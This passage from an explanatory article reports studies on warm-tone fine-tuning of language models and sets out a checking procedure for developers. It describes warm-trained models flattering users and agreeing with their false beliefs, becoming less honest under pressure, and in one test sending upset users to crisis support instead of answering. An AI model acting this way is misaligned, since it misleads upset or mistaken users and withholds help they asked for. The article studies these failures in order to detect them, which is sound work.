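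The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, so the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must describe the worse cases. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

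Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the same questions.

| The user's message also contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| nothing else | 7.4 |
| sadness | 11.9 |
| admiration for the assistant | 5.2 |
| a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The assistant's reliability therefore fell most from the original's for people who were upset or mistaken. Ordinary tests would have missed this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and maths, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

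Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so training alone doesn't seem to explain the harm. The warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

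Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They repeated the method with 15,870 conversations and added a control in which models learned from ChatGPT's original answers, with no change of tone. Those models often got worse too. A small Llama model lost 14 points on maths after neutral training but gained 2 after warm training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is training on conversations that differ from the tests.

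They then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, answers were direct for maths and logic, firm for mistaken beliefs, professional for medical questions and warm for emotional support. The table shows scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true.

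| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| conversations, original tone | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| conversations, warm | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| task examples, all warm | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| task examples, tone suited to the task | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The first three rows support Shi and colleagues, since warm conversations did less harm than neutral ones. In the last two rows, however, uniform warmth left all three models less honest than before, and less honest than the models that matched tone to task, even though the requests were the same. The versions differed in more than tone, because GPT-4o wrote new answers for each one, and its warm answers may have agreed with users more. There was also no neutral version of the task examples, and with only 125 questions, the smaller differences could be chance.

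The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on about a tenth as many conversations, and their cold control covered only models with at least 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues found damage from neutral training in models with eight billion parameters, a size the cold control did not cover. Almost any such training may damage small models, while warmth does further damage when it applies to everything. A developer should therefore train a neutral version alongside a warm one before attributing any damage to the tone.

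Both studies mostly had models imitate warm answers, whereas feedback usually acts through a reward. Shi and colleagues did train one Qwen model with a reward centred on empathy. Its score for answers to counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and honesty from 0.26 to 0.20, while maths stayed at 87%. The drop in honesty amounts to seven or eight answers in a single run, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the same pattern of a warmer manner, intact maths and less honesty.

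*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave models 275 personas and found that all but one of the models were generally less sycophantic with a persona than without one. Among the personas, the more agreeable ones were more sycophantic, so a kind character is probably safer if its description also covers how it disagrees.

### A checking procedure

Before training, the developer should save the current assistant and write down what the feedback is supposed to change, in terms specific enough to test, such as "warmer in personal conversations and otherwise the same". The developer can then run Shapira and colleagues' check on the reward and fix any gap that favours agreement.

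After training, the saved and new versions of the assistant answer the same prompts, and a judge model marks which answer shows more of each trait. With 500 prompts, the number Findeis and colleagues used to compare model families, the margin of error on strength is at most about 0.09. People should check some of the marks. Any large change that wasn't on the written list needs an explanation, even if it seems charming.

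A fixed list of traits wouldn't have included goblins. The toolkit can also search for traits that nobody listed, but rare words need much larger samples. Suppose the share of answers containing "goblin" rose by 175%, from 1 in 1,000 to 2.75 in 1,000. In 500 answers from each version, the word would appear in about one or two answers altogether. In 100,000 answers from each, the count would rise from about 100 to 275. Counting words takes very little computing, so developers should count every word and common phrase, and repeat the count before they reuse any answers as training examples.

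The developer next tests whether the assistant's manner has affected its accuracy, asking each factual question in a plain form, with an expression of sadness, and with a false belief. For example, a user might ask whether they have to pay their late father's debts, ask again while saying how lost they feel, and ask a third time while insisting on the wrong answer. The emotional remark should come before the question in some tests and after it in others, because Shi and colleagues found that its position affected the results. In their tests, the original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% when questions came with emotional remarks, and it sometimes sent people to crisis support instead of answering.

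People outside the labelling pool should then compare the two versions without knowing which is which, because the labellers are likely to approve of an assistant that has learned their tastes. The outsiders should say which answer they prefer and, separately, whether each one is satisfactory, because Li and colleagues found that results on the first question can improve while results on the second get worse. Some of them should use one version for several weeks and then answer again, which would help to catch flattery that people like at first but later find annoying.

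The developer should break down all these results by user group, language and personality setting, with a separate sample for each. An overall win rate can hide a large change in a rarely used setting such as the Nerdy personality.

Meanwhile, experts hold long conversations with the new version. If the assistant writes to bereaved people, the experts should include someone who works with bereaved people. They should record their impressions, with examples, before they see any scores or talk to each other. A short list of known risks, such as flattery and false reassurance, is useful, but the experts also need time to talk to the assistant without a list, since the problem may be one nobody has thought of.

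The last step is to set a rule for when testers' warnings stop a release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and said it might add a test phase for volunteers. It didn't say how strong a signal has to be. If each of ten testers has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless update, at least one will object 65% of the time, and at least two 26% of the time. A rule that stopped a release for every objection would then block most harmless updates, and people would soon ignore it.

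A workable rule would be to hold the release when two testers independently describe the same change, or when one reports something that could seriously harm a user. The team then has to turn the complaint into a test. For example, if two testers write that the assistant "agrees too quickly", the team writes 200 prompts, each containing a mistaken belief, and compares how often the old and new versions correct it. The release goes ahead if the new version does no worse, within a margin set beforehand. The team can't lift the hold because of good user ratings, since users may be rewarding the behaviour that worried the testers. If the new version passes but the testers still object, the team can release it to a small group of volunteers and have the testers read conversations they agree to share.
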